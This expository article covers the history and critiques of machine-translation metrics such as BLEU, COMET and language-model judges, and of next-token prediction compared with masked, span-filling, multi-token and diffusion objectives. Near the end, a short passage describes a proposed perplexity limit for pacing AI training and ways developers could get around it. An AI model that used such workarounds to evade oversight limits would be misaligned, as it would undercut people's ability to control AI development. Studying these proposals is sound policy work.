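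They concluded that BLEU is suitable for following changes to one program or comparing programs of the same type, but not for comparing different types. They called the brevity penalty "a stop-gap measure", since BLEU cannot directly check how much of a reference the translation covers. They accepted BLEU for tuning programs "until a better metric has been proposed". They also suggested revisiting some ideas, such as using grammar or the different senses of a word, that researchers had dropped because BLEU scores had failed to rise.

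### Outliers and small differences

Rule-based programs later became rare in translation contests, and by 2016 human judges mostly preferred the statistical ones too. This removed one source of error, but programs of the same type were still hard to compare when their scores were close.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, examined BLEU with data from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. WMT holds one contest for translation programs and another for *metrics*, which score those programs automatically. The metrics contest had ranked metrics by how well their scores correlated with human ratings. If one translation program is far worse than the others, almost any metric will give it a low score, and that alone can produce a high correlation even when the metric is useless for comparing the others.

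In 2019, outliers inflated BLEU's correlation with human judgments. For English to German, the correlation was 0.97 across 22 translation programs, but 0.81 once Mathur and colleagues removed the two outliers. For English to Kazakh, it fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The correlation for YiSi-2, a metric that uses no reference translation, fell from 0.92 to −0.01 on English to German.

Mathur and colleagues also compared pairs of programs, since a researcher usually wants to know whether a new program beats an old one. When BLEU showed a statistically significant gap of up to three points, people saw no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. When the gap was three to five points, they saw no significant difference in about a quarter. When BLEU showed no significant gap, people still preferred one program in half of the pairs. Most papers at the time claimed gains of one or two points,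 and by this reckoning about half of those gains were real. Mathur and colleagues recommended replacing BLEU with better metrics and having people confirm any important result.

### Why 108 rivals made little difference

BLEU received a test-of-time award from a leading language-technology conference in 2018, although by then it had lost to other metrics in every round of the WMT metrics contest. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) showed that these losses had made little difference. They read 769 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2010 to 2020 that compared at least two translation programs.

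BLEU scores appeared in 98.8 per cent of the papers. Overall, 74.3 per cent used no other metric and no human evaluation, and the figure for 2019 and 2020 was 82.1 per cent. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics that they said were better. Outside the papers that introduced them, 89 per cent of these metrics never appeared in a translation paper at the conferences surveyed, and only two, RIBES and chrF, appeared in more than two papers.

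The usual defence of BLEU is that a cheap, shared score makes everyday research possible. *Scalable Machine Translation in Memory Constrained Environments* (2016), a thesis that uses BLEU throughout, lists its advantages as quick feedback on new features, cheap comparison between research groups and freedom from human judges' subjective errors. In 2019 WMT typically collected 1,500 to 2,500 human ratings for each program, so a team that tested ten versions a day to the same standard would need about 20,000 ratings a day. Researchers also used software that adjusted a program's settings to raise its BLEU score, which would have been impossible with human judges.

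This is a good reason to use an automatic metric, but not to choose BLEU over chrF, which compares runs of characters instead of words. ChrF costs just as little to run, comes in the same standard software and matched human judgement better in tests at the time.

Marie and colleagues suspect that researchers stayed with BLEU because they wanted results comparable with earlier work and felt they knew what a one-point difference meant. Reviewers added pressure; one was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported scores on a rival metric, METEOR, but not on BLEU. This looks like lock-in, since researchers who switched would lose a shared basis for comparison.

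Many of those scores were not actually comparable. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40 per cent of the papers compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers, but a BLEU score depends on how the researcher treats capital letters and punctuation and splits the text into words. Marie and colleagues processed one program's Chinese-to-English translations in several common ways and got scores from 36.6 to 39.5, a larger difference than the improvement most papers claimed. SacreBLEU had standardised the calculation in 2018, but many researchers who copied scores did not use it.

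### Learned metrics

Eventually, models trained to imitate human judges partly displaced BLEU. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) starts from a language model pretrained on many languages. This model converts the original sentence, the program's translation and the reference into lists of numbers, and a second network uses them to predict the rating a person would give. Rei and colleagues trained the system on people's ratings of earlier translations. A good synonym, which BLEU would count as an error, can therefore earn a high score.

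*Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022), whose subtitle begins "Stop Using BLEU", reports on that year's metrics contest. The contest used errors marked by professional translators and trained raters in translations for three language pairs, because the ordinary WMT ratings, which Mathur and colleagues had relied on, were unreliable for good translations and even placed human translations below machine ones. Of the 13 metrics that used a reference, BLEU came last and a new version of COMET came second. For the first time since 2008, nobody submitted a new metric based purely on matching words or characters.

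Some of the organisers worked for Unbabel, the company that developed COMET, and Unbabel and Google paid for the human ratings. These ties are a reason to want independent confirmation, though BLEU had ranked below other metrics in these contests for years before COMET existed.

Some researchers have switched away from BLEU. The thesis *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) changes its main metric from BLEU to COMET partway through. The survey by Marie and colleagues ends in 2020, before most of these switches could have happened, so it cannot show how common they have become.

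### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can judge translations without special training. A researcher gives it the original text and the translation and asks for a score, for example from 0 to 100. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested twelve models this way alongside older metrics and specially built judges. The table gives results for some of them, averaged over the 14 language pairs that had references. The first column of percentages shows how often a metric or judge matched people's judgment of which of two programs was better. The second shows how often it matched their judgment of which of two translations of the same passage was better, or whether the two were equally good.

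| Metric or judge | Used a reference? | Agreement on programs | Agreement on single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 85% | 49% |
| Claude 4 | No | 84% | 35% |
| TASER (uses OpenAI's o3) | Yes | 85% | 55% |
| TASER (uses OpenAI's o3) | No | 83% | 50% |
| chrF | Yes | 78% | 55% |
| BLEU | Yes | 77% | 54% |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 70% | 54% |

Language models were the best at ranking translation programs, but without a reference they were worse than BLEU at judging single passages. Errors on individual passages partly cancel out over a whole test set, and BLEU's inventors justified their crude score the same way. The two TASER entries suggest that some of the language models' weakness on single passages came from not having a reference. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

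COMET-22's poor result was surprising because BLEU had finished far behind it three years earlier. Lavie and colleagues point out that the 2025 texts were longer and deliberately difficult, and that the contest covered more varied languages, but they do not settle on an explanation. One possible factor is that developers now tune translation programs to do well on learned metrics, as they once did with BLEU, which may make those metrics worse at predicting human opinion. When Lavie and colleagues repeated the analysis on a selection of programs to examine this effect, COMET-22's agreement with people rose by six percentage points to match BLEU's, which hardly changed.

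Tests designed to expose weaknesses in automatic evaluators, including language models, found several across the group. The evaluators could give good scores to fluent text unrelated to the original, showed systematic gender bias, gave unstable scores to very bad translations, and agreed poorly with people on languages with little training data. In addition, language models favour their own answers, which makes them doubtful judges on other benchmarks. These weaknesses matter more now that developers also use such judgements to train models.

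Cost is also an issue again, since BLEU is almost free to run once a reference exists. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) note in *CompactQE* that the best evaluators that work without a reference rely on huge commercial language models, which also raises concerns about the privacy of the texts. They propose smaller open models as a cheaper alternative, and found that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agreed more closely with human rankings of translation programs than traditional neural metrics did.

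BLEU needs independent human reference translations, which are also becoming less common. For its 2026 evaluation contest, WMT (2026) offered references for only some language pairs, and these were machine translations that people had corrected or that software had selected and checked. A BLEU score against such a reference would tend to favour any program whose wording resembled the machine draft. In 2025, the organisers of the main translation contest also used automatic scores, some of them from GPT-4.1, to help choose which programs people would evaluate.

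## Next-word prediction, from speech recognition to GPT

A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, predicting each token from the text so far. Researchers adopted next-word prediction twice, for different reasons. In the late 1970s, a speech recognition group at IBM needed a way to assign a probability to any English sentence, and had no grammar that could do it. Four decades later, OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, used prediction to prepare models for other tasks. It then found that a good enough predictor could do some of those tasks without further training.

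### Shannon's guessing game

The idea of predicting text is older than either project. In 1951 the Bell Labs mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, tried to measure how much information a letter of English carries. He used *entropy*, the average number of binary digits, or bits, that the most efficient code would need for each letter. If all 26 letters were equally likely, entropy would be log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. It falls to 4.14 bits after allowing for the frequency of each letter, to 3.56 if the previous letter is known, and to about 3.3 if the previous two are known.

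Shannon had no frequency tables for longer runs of letters, so he used people, who know much about the statistics of their own language. A volunteer guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time and learned the right answer after each guess. In one passage of 129 characters, the volunteer got 89 right. In a second version, the volunteer kept guessing until correct, and needed only one guess for 79 of 102 characters. First guesses improved with more context, from 36 right in 100 with two preceding letters to 80 in 100 with a hundred preceding letters. Shannon estimated from such results that ordinary literary English carries roughly one bit per letter.

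He explained the link between guessing and information with an imaginary twin. Suppose the volunteer writes down only the letters they guessed wrong, with a dash for each correct guess. An identical twin, who would make the same guesses, could rebuild the whole passage from that shorter record. A good predictor can therefore serve as a good compressor.

Shannon used a person as his predictor rather than training a model, and he wanted the predictions only as a measurement. His theory also gave no reason to prefer reading from left to right. The entropy is the same in both directions, and a volunteer who guessed backwards did almost as well, with 66 correct first guesses against 70 for forward guessing.

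### IBM's word triples

Jelinek's group at IBM needed predictions because many phrases sound alike. "The last ferry" and "the last fairy" are hard to tell apart by ear, and a listener at a harbour picks the first because people there are more likely to say it. The group's recogniser looked for the word sequence W that made this product largest:

P(A | W) × P(W)

Here A is the recorded sound. The first factor is the probability of that sound if the speaker said W. The second, which the group called the *language model*, is the probability that a speaker would say W.

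At first the researchers didn't have to estimate P(W). Their speakers read sentences from a small artificial grammar, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol", and the grammar fixed the probability of every sentence. Around 1978 they moved on to sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, which had a vocabulary of 5,000 words and unknown probabilities. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, the text of a 2009 award speech, Jelinek recalled that they thought the answer should involve English grammar. The linguist Stan Petrick said he would "just make a little grammar", but he never did. John Cocke, an IBM computer designer, suggested that they use *trigrams*, or sequences of three words.

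The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given all the words before it. A trigram model keeps only the last two of those earlier words:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₖ) ≈ P(w₁, w₂) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × P(w₄ | w₂, w₃) × … × P(wₖ | wₖ₋₂, wₖ₋₁)

Each factor is estimated by counting. Suppose a ferry company's e-mails contain "leaves at" 20 times, followed by "nine" eight times and never by "midnight". After "leaves at", "nine" gets a probability of 8/20, or 0.4, and "midnight" gets zero. If a passenger says "the ferry leaves at midnight", the product of the factors is zero, and the recogniser will get the sentence wrong however clearly the passenger speaks. More text can only partly solve this, because a vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion three-word sequences, and even hundreds of millions of words of training text leave out many that people later use.

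The IBM group's remedy was a form of *smoothing*, which moves some probability from the triples in the training text to those missing from it. They mixed the trigram frequency with the frequencies of pairs and single words:

P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

Each f is a frequency in the training text, and the three weights, here 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, add up to 1. If "midnight" follows 10 of the 500 uses of "at" and accounts for 20 of the 100,000 words in the e-mails, its probability after "leaves at" is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.0002, or about 0.006. That is low, but the recogniser can now get the sentence right. If "nine" follows 50 of the uses of "at" and accounts for 100 of the words, its probability drops from 0.4 to 0.27.

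Smoothing became a research subject. Chen and Goodman (1999) compared the main methods and found that their relative performance depended more on the amount of training data than on any other factor they examined. Better smoothing also improved speech recognition, so work on the crude model remained useful.

### The struggle to replace the trigram

The trigram was a stopgap. Jelinek recalled that the group was unhappy with its "crude" model and "sure" that an appropriate grammatical approach would do better. The quotation marks around "sure" are his own and probably reflect some hindsight, but there is also evidence from the time. More than a decade after Cocke's suggestion, Jelinek, who led the group, was still publicly looking for a better model in a conference paper titled *Up from trigrams!* and subtitled "the struggle for improved language models" (Jelinek, 1991).

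The group worked seriously on alternatives to the trigram. In 1987, to learn grammar from data, it commissioned the University of Lancaster to make a *treebank*, a collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked by hand. This led to SPATTER, a program that works out the structure of a sentence, but Jelinek does not mention in his speech any grammatical model that replaced the trigram. The researchers also tried using the preceding words' parts of speech, which did not help as they had hoped. A summer intern, Ronnie Rosenfeld, built a model in which the topic of a text could influence the next word, so that "harbour" early in an e-mail might make "ferry" more likely much later.

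Decision trees beat the trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. A decision tree sorts the preceding text into groups by a series of questions, so it can use more than those two words. Jelinek's group decided that the gain was too small to justify the extra complication, and he added that the huge amount of text now on the internet made it even less worthwhile. The internet can only have become a reason later, so the original objection was the effort required. That is a sensible reason for engineers to reject a method, but it is little evidence of how far somebody could have developed it.

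### Loss, perplexity and teacher forcing

The same group at IBM invented *perplexity*, originally to measure how hard a recognition task was. DARPA's contractors had described their artificial grammar by the average number of branches from each point, which ignores that some continuations are more likely than others. Perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the entropy, accounts for these differences. IBM's grammar had a perplexity of about 7 and DARPA's had 2, so a high recognition score on DARPA's task was less impressive than it looked.

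Researchers now use perplexity mostly to grade models on a fixed text. The calculation, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sets out in everyday terms, starts from the probability that the model gave to each true token. The average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities is the *cross-entropy loss*, also called log-perplexity. For a text of T tokens:

loss = −(1/T) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂| x₁) + … + ln p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)]

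perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model reads "The last ferry", and the next three tokens are "leaves", "at" and "nine". It gives them probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. The negative natural logarithms are 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08. The loss is their average, 1.39, and the perplexity is the exponential of the loss, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

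With logarithms to base 2, the three tokens have losses of 2, 1 and 3 bits, for a total of 6. Greene (2026) points out in *Compression and Intelligence* that this total is also the smallest number of bits to which the text can be compressed using the model's predictions, and that practical methods come very close. Training a language model is therefore the same as training a compressor, with the model in place of Shannon's identical twin.

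During training, the model always predicts the next token from the true preceding text, a practice called *teacher forcing*. Suppose the text reads "leaves at nine", but the model gives "ten" the highest probability after "leaves at". The software records the loss on "nine", and the model then predicts the token after "leaves at nine". Because a wrong prediction never becomes part of the text used for the next one, a passage of 1,001 tokens supplies 1,000 training examples, which the networks behind today's chatbots can process in parallel. Nobody has to label the text, which is also true when counting trigrams.

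The disadvantage of teacher forcing appears when the model generates text and has to continue from its own output. After an early mistake, that output may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model has had little training in how to recover.

### Prediction as preparation, up to GPT-1

A trigram model treats words as unrelated labels, so seeing "the ferry leaves at nine" many times teaches it nothing about "the boat departs at ten". In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, represented each word as a list of numbers that a neural network learned along with its other parameters. Words used in similar ways ended up with similar lists, so what the network learned about "ferry" also applied to "boat". Bengio and colleagues still had the same goal as Jelinek, to better estimate the probability of the next word.

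By 2013, many researchers wanted the list of numbers a model learned for each word more than they wanted its predictions. Google's word2vec, released that year, learned these lists by predicting a word from its neighbours on both sides, or the neighbours from the word. Its users generally discarded the predictor and used the lists as input for another program, such as one that sorted film reviews.

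In 2017, OpenAI found something similar in a larger network trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of the network's 4,096 internal units tracked whether a review was favourable, although the training data included no labels for this. The researchers had not expected to find this property in a single unit, which they called the sentiment neuron.

GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, turned this into a general method. The company pretrained a model to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it separately for tasks such as answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The fine-tuned models set records on nine of twelve benchmarks. The main attraction of the method was that it could learn from plain text, which was plentiful, while labelled examples were scarce. OpenAI acknowledged in its paper that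 it was unclear which training objective produced the most useful representations of text, and noted that researchers had also tried translation and discourse coherence. Google's BERT, released later that year, was pretrained to predict masked words instead.

### Prediction as the product, in GPT-2 and GPT-3

With GPT-2, OpenAI dropped the separate fine-tuning. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues criticised existing systems as narrow experts that needed a new labelled dataset for each task. One possible solution was to train a single system on many tasks, but the most ambitious attempts had combined only 10 and 17 pairs of datasets and objectives. Radford and colleagues compared each pair to a single training example, so they thought a general system might need hundreds or thousands of pairs, and they doubted that people could create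 enough.

Their alternative relied on the many tasks and solutions that appear in ordinary text. One web page in their training data quoted a Canadian politician in French and continued "which translates as", followed by the English. A model has to translate the French to predict the English well.

Radford and colleagues argued that a model trained only to predict text could, in principle, learn to answer questions. A question and its answer can be written as one string of tokens. Training a model to answer questions lowers its loss on the answer tokens, while ordinary language modelling lowers its loss on all the tokens. A model that predicted every token as well as possible would therefore also predict the answers as well as possible. They noted that real training might never get that far, and that in early experiments this way of learning was much slower than training on the tasks directly.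 Even a perfect predictor of web pages would give the answer that a page is likely to contain, which may be a popular mistake.

GPT-2's results were uneven but remarkable for a model with no task-specific training. On a test of conversational reading comprehension, it matched or beat three of four earlier systems without the 127,000 training examples they had learned from. In another test, the model had to predict the last word of passages chosen so that people need at least 50 tokens of context to guess it. A trigram model would use only two words of that context. The previous best accuracy was 59 per cent, for a system that could choose only among words already in the passage. GPT-2 reached 63 per cent with a filter that removed unsuitable words.

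OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications*, put the model's ability to write coherent paragraphs first and described its reading comprehension, translation and summarisation as rudimentary. Generating text had become a use in its own right, and in 2020 GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters against GPT-2's 1.5 billion, made it the normal way to use a language model. A user could type a few examples of a task and then a new case, and the model would continue the pattern without any change to its parameters.

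### Was it a considered bet?

By 2019 next-word prediction was in some ways a default choice. Radford and colleagues, explaining why GPT-2 breaks the probability of a text into one factor per token, wrote that "it is common to factorize" it this way, and cited a 1980 paper by Jelinek and his IBM colleague Robert Mercer alongside Bengio's. They added that text has a natural order and that the method makes it easy to generate text and calculate its probability. These are good practical reasons to use the method, but they do not explain why it should produce a general-purpose system.

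Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an author of the GPT-1 and GPT-2 papers, gave the best-known explanation of why a model might learn about the world by predicting the next word. In a 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, he described a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page. To predict the name, a reader has to follow the plot and weigh the clues. Sutskever concluded that a model can predict text very well only if it captures something of the world that produced the text, including people's motives and circumstances.

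The argument is persuasive for a nearly perfect predictor but less so for an ordinary one, because the loss gives difficult tokens no special weight. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens, and a model that gave the culprit's name a probability of 0.1 improves to 0.9. Its loss on that token falls by 2.2, but the average over the novel falls by only 0.00002. Better prediction of spelling or punctuation could easily lower the average more. The GPT-3 paper warned that larger models might eventually reach the limits of this training objective, which treats every token as equally important, and suggested using objectives learned from people as one way forward.

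Sutskever's example also came after ChatGPT had succeeded, when almost any choice behind it could look like foresight, but Radford and colleagues had published the idea in 2019. Their "speculation" was that a sufficiently large model would learn to perform tasks in order to predict text better. They also cited doubts about this kind of objective that Sutskever and others had published in 2015, so they had considered a reason it might fail. Like Jelinek's group at IBM, they chose prediction partly because text was easy to obtain, but they did not see prediction as a substitute for a theory they expected to arrive.

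### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published evidence of how next-word prediction has performed since. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, describes modern AI as mostly a set of techniques for harnessing the intelligence that comes from "training a compressor", or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. Pachocki released the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models (the models as they stand after pretraining) on a fixed sample of the company's own code kept out of the training data.

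Two days later METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an analysis of the 13 released models in the record, which begins with GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Until February 2026 log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 14 per cent a year after it.

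*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz on Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that before the recent drop in perplexity, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models became far more capable over those years, so most of the improvement must have come from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. Pretraining started to improve again with GPT-5.3. Raschka argues that pretraining had never stopped mattering, because it gives a model the knowledge that the later stages teach it to use.

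People disagree about what caused the acceleration. The pseudonymous forum writer gw thinks OpenAI was catching up (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). In gw's account, the company failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the recent pace is a poor guide to the next few years, because OpenAI can apply that backlog of research only once.

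The measurements may also be misleading. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small, and the figures may not account for the new token vocabulary introduced with GPT-4o. In the ferry example, "leaves at nine" took 6 bits over three tokens, or 2 bits each. If a new vocabulary joined "leaves at" into one token and the total stayed at 6 bits, the average would rise to 3 bits per token even though the predictions were no worse. This could hide real progress between GPT-4 and its successors.

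Broader measures of what models can do have not shown the same sudden change. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use a long output, so a better score on single tokens does not necessarily raise these measures by the same amount.

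Next-token predictors are clearly still improving, but a chart of one company's models cannot show how a different objective would have done with as much money and effort. The chart also plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training computation, which would help to separate the gains due to better methods from those due to bigger budgets.

Pachocki also wants developers to use perplexity as a shared measure for setting safety limits. They would agree not to train models past a certain score until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but think companies could get around it. For instance, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They also ask how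 the limit would apply to a company that stopped training on next-token prediction. A perplexity limit would be simplest to apply to developers who kept that objective, which could give them a regulatory reason to keep it as well as a technical one.

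## The alternatives to next-word prediction and how they compared

GPT-1 led the language benchmarks for only a few months before Google's BERT, trained with a different objective, overtook it. Google researchers had published two more objectives by 2020, and other groups have since built models that fill in a text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. Several teams have run controlled comparisons of these methods with next-token prediction, so there is better evidence than usual about why it remained the default.

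### Three objectives on one sentence

When a next-token model reads "The last ferry leaves at nine", it has to predict "ferry" from "The last" alone, although "leaves at nine" would help. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) argued that this restriction could be very harmful for tasks such as finding the answer to a question in a passage, where the whole passage is available from the start. But a network that reads in both directions can see the word it is supposed to predict, so Devlin and colleagues hid some of the words and trained the network to predict them, a method called *masked-word prediction*.

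BERT's training software picks 15 per cent of the tokens at random and trains the model to recover them. It replaces 80 per cent of the chosen tokens with blanks and 10 per cent with random words, and leaves the other 10 per cent unchanged, because a model trained only on blanks would be poorly prepared for ordinary text, which has none.

Google's T5 learns to fill in missing *spans*, or runs of consecutive tokens. The software replaces each span with a single marker, and the model writes out each marker followed by the tokens it replaced. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) gives the example of a 500-token passage with 75 tokens (15 per cent) hidden in 25 spans, an average of three per span. Because T5 both reads and writes text, one model can handle many tasks. As *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, the user puts a description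 of the task, such as "Summarize", in front of the input.

The third method, from *ELECTRA* (2020), is *replaced-token detection*. A small network fills the blank with a plausible word, such as "train", and the main model labels every word in the sentence as original or replaced. Developers then discard the small network and fine-tune the main model. This model learns from every token instead of 15 per cent of them. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) reports that this method matched BERT with half the computation.

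| Objective | What the model reads | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | The last | ferry |
| Masked-word prediction (BERT) | The last (blank) leaves at nine | ferry |
| Span filling (T5) | The last (gap A) at nine | (gap A) ferry leaves (end) |
| Replaced-token detection (ELECTRA) | The last train leaves at nine | original, original, replaced, original, original, original |

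### BERT's lead over GPT-1

The larger version of BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, the collection of English-language tasks, against 72.8 for GPT-1. It also had about three times as many parameters and four times as much training text. A smaller BERT, the same size as GPT-1, still scored higher, with 79.6 against 75.1 on an average that left out one faulty task.

To test the effect of the objective alone, Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right model on the same text and with the same settings as BERT. The masked model did better on every task they tried, but the margin varied widely. It scored 87.9 against 77.8 at finding answers in a passage, and 92.6 against 92.1 at judging whether film reviews were favourable. The masked model needed slightly more training steps to converge, as expected when a model predicts only 15 per cent of the words, but its accuracy on a test of logical inference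 overtook the left-to-right model's almost immediately.

There was good evidence that masked-word prediction was a better choice than next-word prediction for models that developers meant to fine-tune for one task at a time.

### Why developers moved to next-token prediction anyway

The best-known explanation comes from Yi Tay, a former Google Brain researcher, in *What happened to BERT & T5?* Tay points out that a model trained by masking learns from only a small share of the tokens it processes, while a model trained on next-token prediction learns from nearly all of them and so gets more out of the same computation. He also thinks filling gaps is an unnatural format, which makes the models awkward to prompt with a few examples. But he thinks the main reason is that, between 2018 and 2021, people stopped fine-tuning a separate model for each task and began looking for one model that could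 do everything. BERT needed an extra output layer for each task, whereas T5 and the GPT models could give any answer as text.

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) notes that a T5 model trained only on span filling was never given natural text without markers, and that every output it was trained to produce began with one. If a passenger asks such a model when the last ferry leaves, its reply will most likely begin with a marker. More training on ordinary text can correct this.

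Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) ran the comparison most relevant to Tay's account in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* They trained six models on 168 billion tokens each, with roughly equal computation, and tested them on about 30 tasks without task-specific examples. Straight after pretraining, the ordinary next-token model did best, averaging 44.2 per cent, compared with 32.9 for guessing. Two designs that read part of the text in both directions before predicting the rest scored 43.5 and 39.9. The researchers left the masked models out of this round because those models could not follow prompts without further training.

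They then fine-tuned all the models on a large mixture of tasks written as prompts, and the ranking reversed. The best model had been pretrained by span filling, although its pretraining loss covered only 18 per cent of the tokens it processed, against 100 per cent for the next-token model. Tay is right that masked training learns from fewer tokens, but this was not enough to make it worse. ELECTRA also suggests that the number of tokens learned from was not decisive, since it learned from every token but could not write text, and the field still moved on from it.

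The span-filling result was partly due to the network's design. The winning model had a separate encoder, which reads the input in both directions, and a decoder, which writes the output. It had 11 billion parameters, while the others had 4.8 billion, though it took about the same amount of compute to train. When Wang, Roberts and colleagues trained a GPT-style network on span filling, it did much worse. They did not test open-ended writing, which they thought the winning model might be unsuited to, or the reinforcement learning that developers now apply after pretraining.

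Lock-in is an unlikely explanation for the move to next-token prediction, because switching objectives took much less training than starting again. Wang, Roberts and colleagues turned a finished next-token model into a masked one with 30 per cent of the training a new masked model would have needed. A developer could therefore have both models for about 1.3 times the training of one. Starting with a masked model and converting it to next-token prediction took more, about 1.6 times the training of one model. The researchers recommended starting with next-token prediction, even for developers who wanted the benefits of masking later.

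Tay reports that developers still often mix gap filling into next-token training, especially for models that write code, because a programmer may want to insert a line in the middle of a file. Tay considers gap filling a useful supplement but insufficient by itself.

### A route-finding task that next-token training fails to teach

A different objection is that next-token training can prevent a model from learning to plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argued this in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, using a simple route-finding task.

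In this example, five ferry routes run out from a harbour, each with four stops, and no two routes share a stop. The model is given the last stop on one route as its destination, along with a shuffled list of all the links between neighbouring stops. It must list that route's four stops in order from the harbour. Only the first stop is difficult, because the model must trace the route back from the destination to find it. After that, the model can look up each next stop, because only one link leads onward.

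Teacher forcing always gives the model the correct earlier stops during training, so the model can get the last three stops right by looking up links, without tracing anything. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

The cheat also removes the training signal that could have taught the model to trace the route back from the destination. If the model had to name the third stop without knowing the second, tracing one link back would help. Tracing two links would help it name the second stop, and it could build up to the whole route. With the lookup available, only for the first stop does tracing still help, so the model would have to learn the entire procedure at once.

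A model that never learns this can only guess the first stop. When the software supplies the true earlier stops, the model gets 80 per cent of the stops right, which looks good. Without them, it picks the right route one time in five and otherwise follows a wrong one to the end. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how this compounds a known weakness of teacher forcing, that a model has to continue from its own mistakes.

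Bachmann and Nagarajan confirmed that their models had learned the cheat. They also tried hiding the earlier stops during training, so the model had to produce the whole route without them. This allowed some models to learn the task, which supports their diagnosis. However, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the method did not work consistently.

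The difficulty depends on the order in which the model writes the answer. If it could write the route from the destination back to the harbour, every step would be a lookup, and next-token training should teach it easily. A model that writes out its working before answering could do that. Some evidence also suggests that ordinary next-token models look ahead. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers could read the next two or three tokens from the internal state of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. But looking two or three tokens ahead is much less than planning a route.

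The task is simple to state, yet next-token training can fail on it. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that the same failure affects a wider class of planning problems, but this is still a conjecture.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Leading developers have adopted one alternative, *multi-token prediction*, probably because it differs so little from next-word prediction. The main part of the network processes the text so far, and several output layers each predict a different future token. After "The last ferry", one layer predicts "leaves", the next "at" and a third "nine". Wyatt and colleagues trace the idea to ProphetNet in 2020 and list DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, among those that use it.

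Training a model to predict several tokens at once weakens the Clever Hans cheat, since the layer that predicts the second stop on a ferry route does not receive the first as input. It can also speed up text generation if the model outputs several of its predictions together.

In the basic version, the model predicts each token in a run separately from the same text, then multiplies the probabilities to get the probability of the run. Suppose the next two words could be "at nine" or "in May". One layer might predict "at" and the other "May", because neither prediction depends on the other. A developer can avoid this by discarding the extra layers after training, which leaves an ordinary next-token model.

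### How diffusion language models work

*Diffusion language models* differ more from next-token prediction. The name comes from image generators that start with random noise and gradually remove it. The most common type for text, masked diffusion, starts with a row of blanks.

Masked diffusion models are trained much like BERT, except that the share of hidden tokens varies. *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes how. For each passage, the software draws a number t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. The model predicts all the hidden tokens, and the software adds up their losses and divides by t, so that lightly masked passages count as much as heavily masked ones. Unlike BERT, which always sees most of the sentence, a diffusion model also trains on passages that are almost entirely hidden, so it can generate text without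 any to start from.

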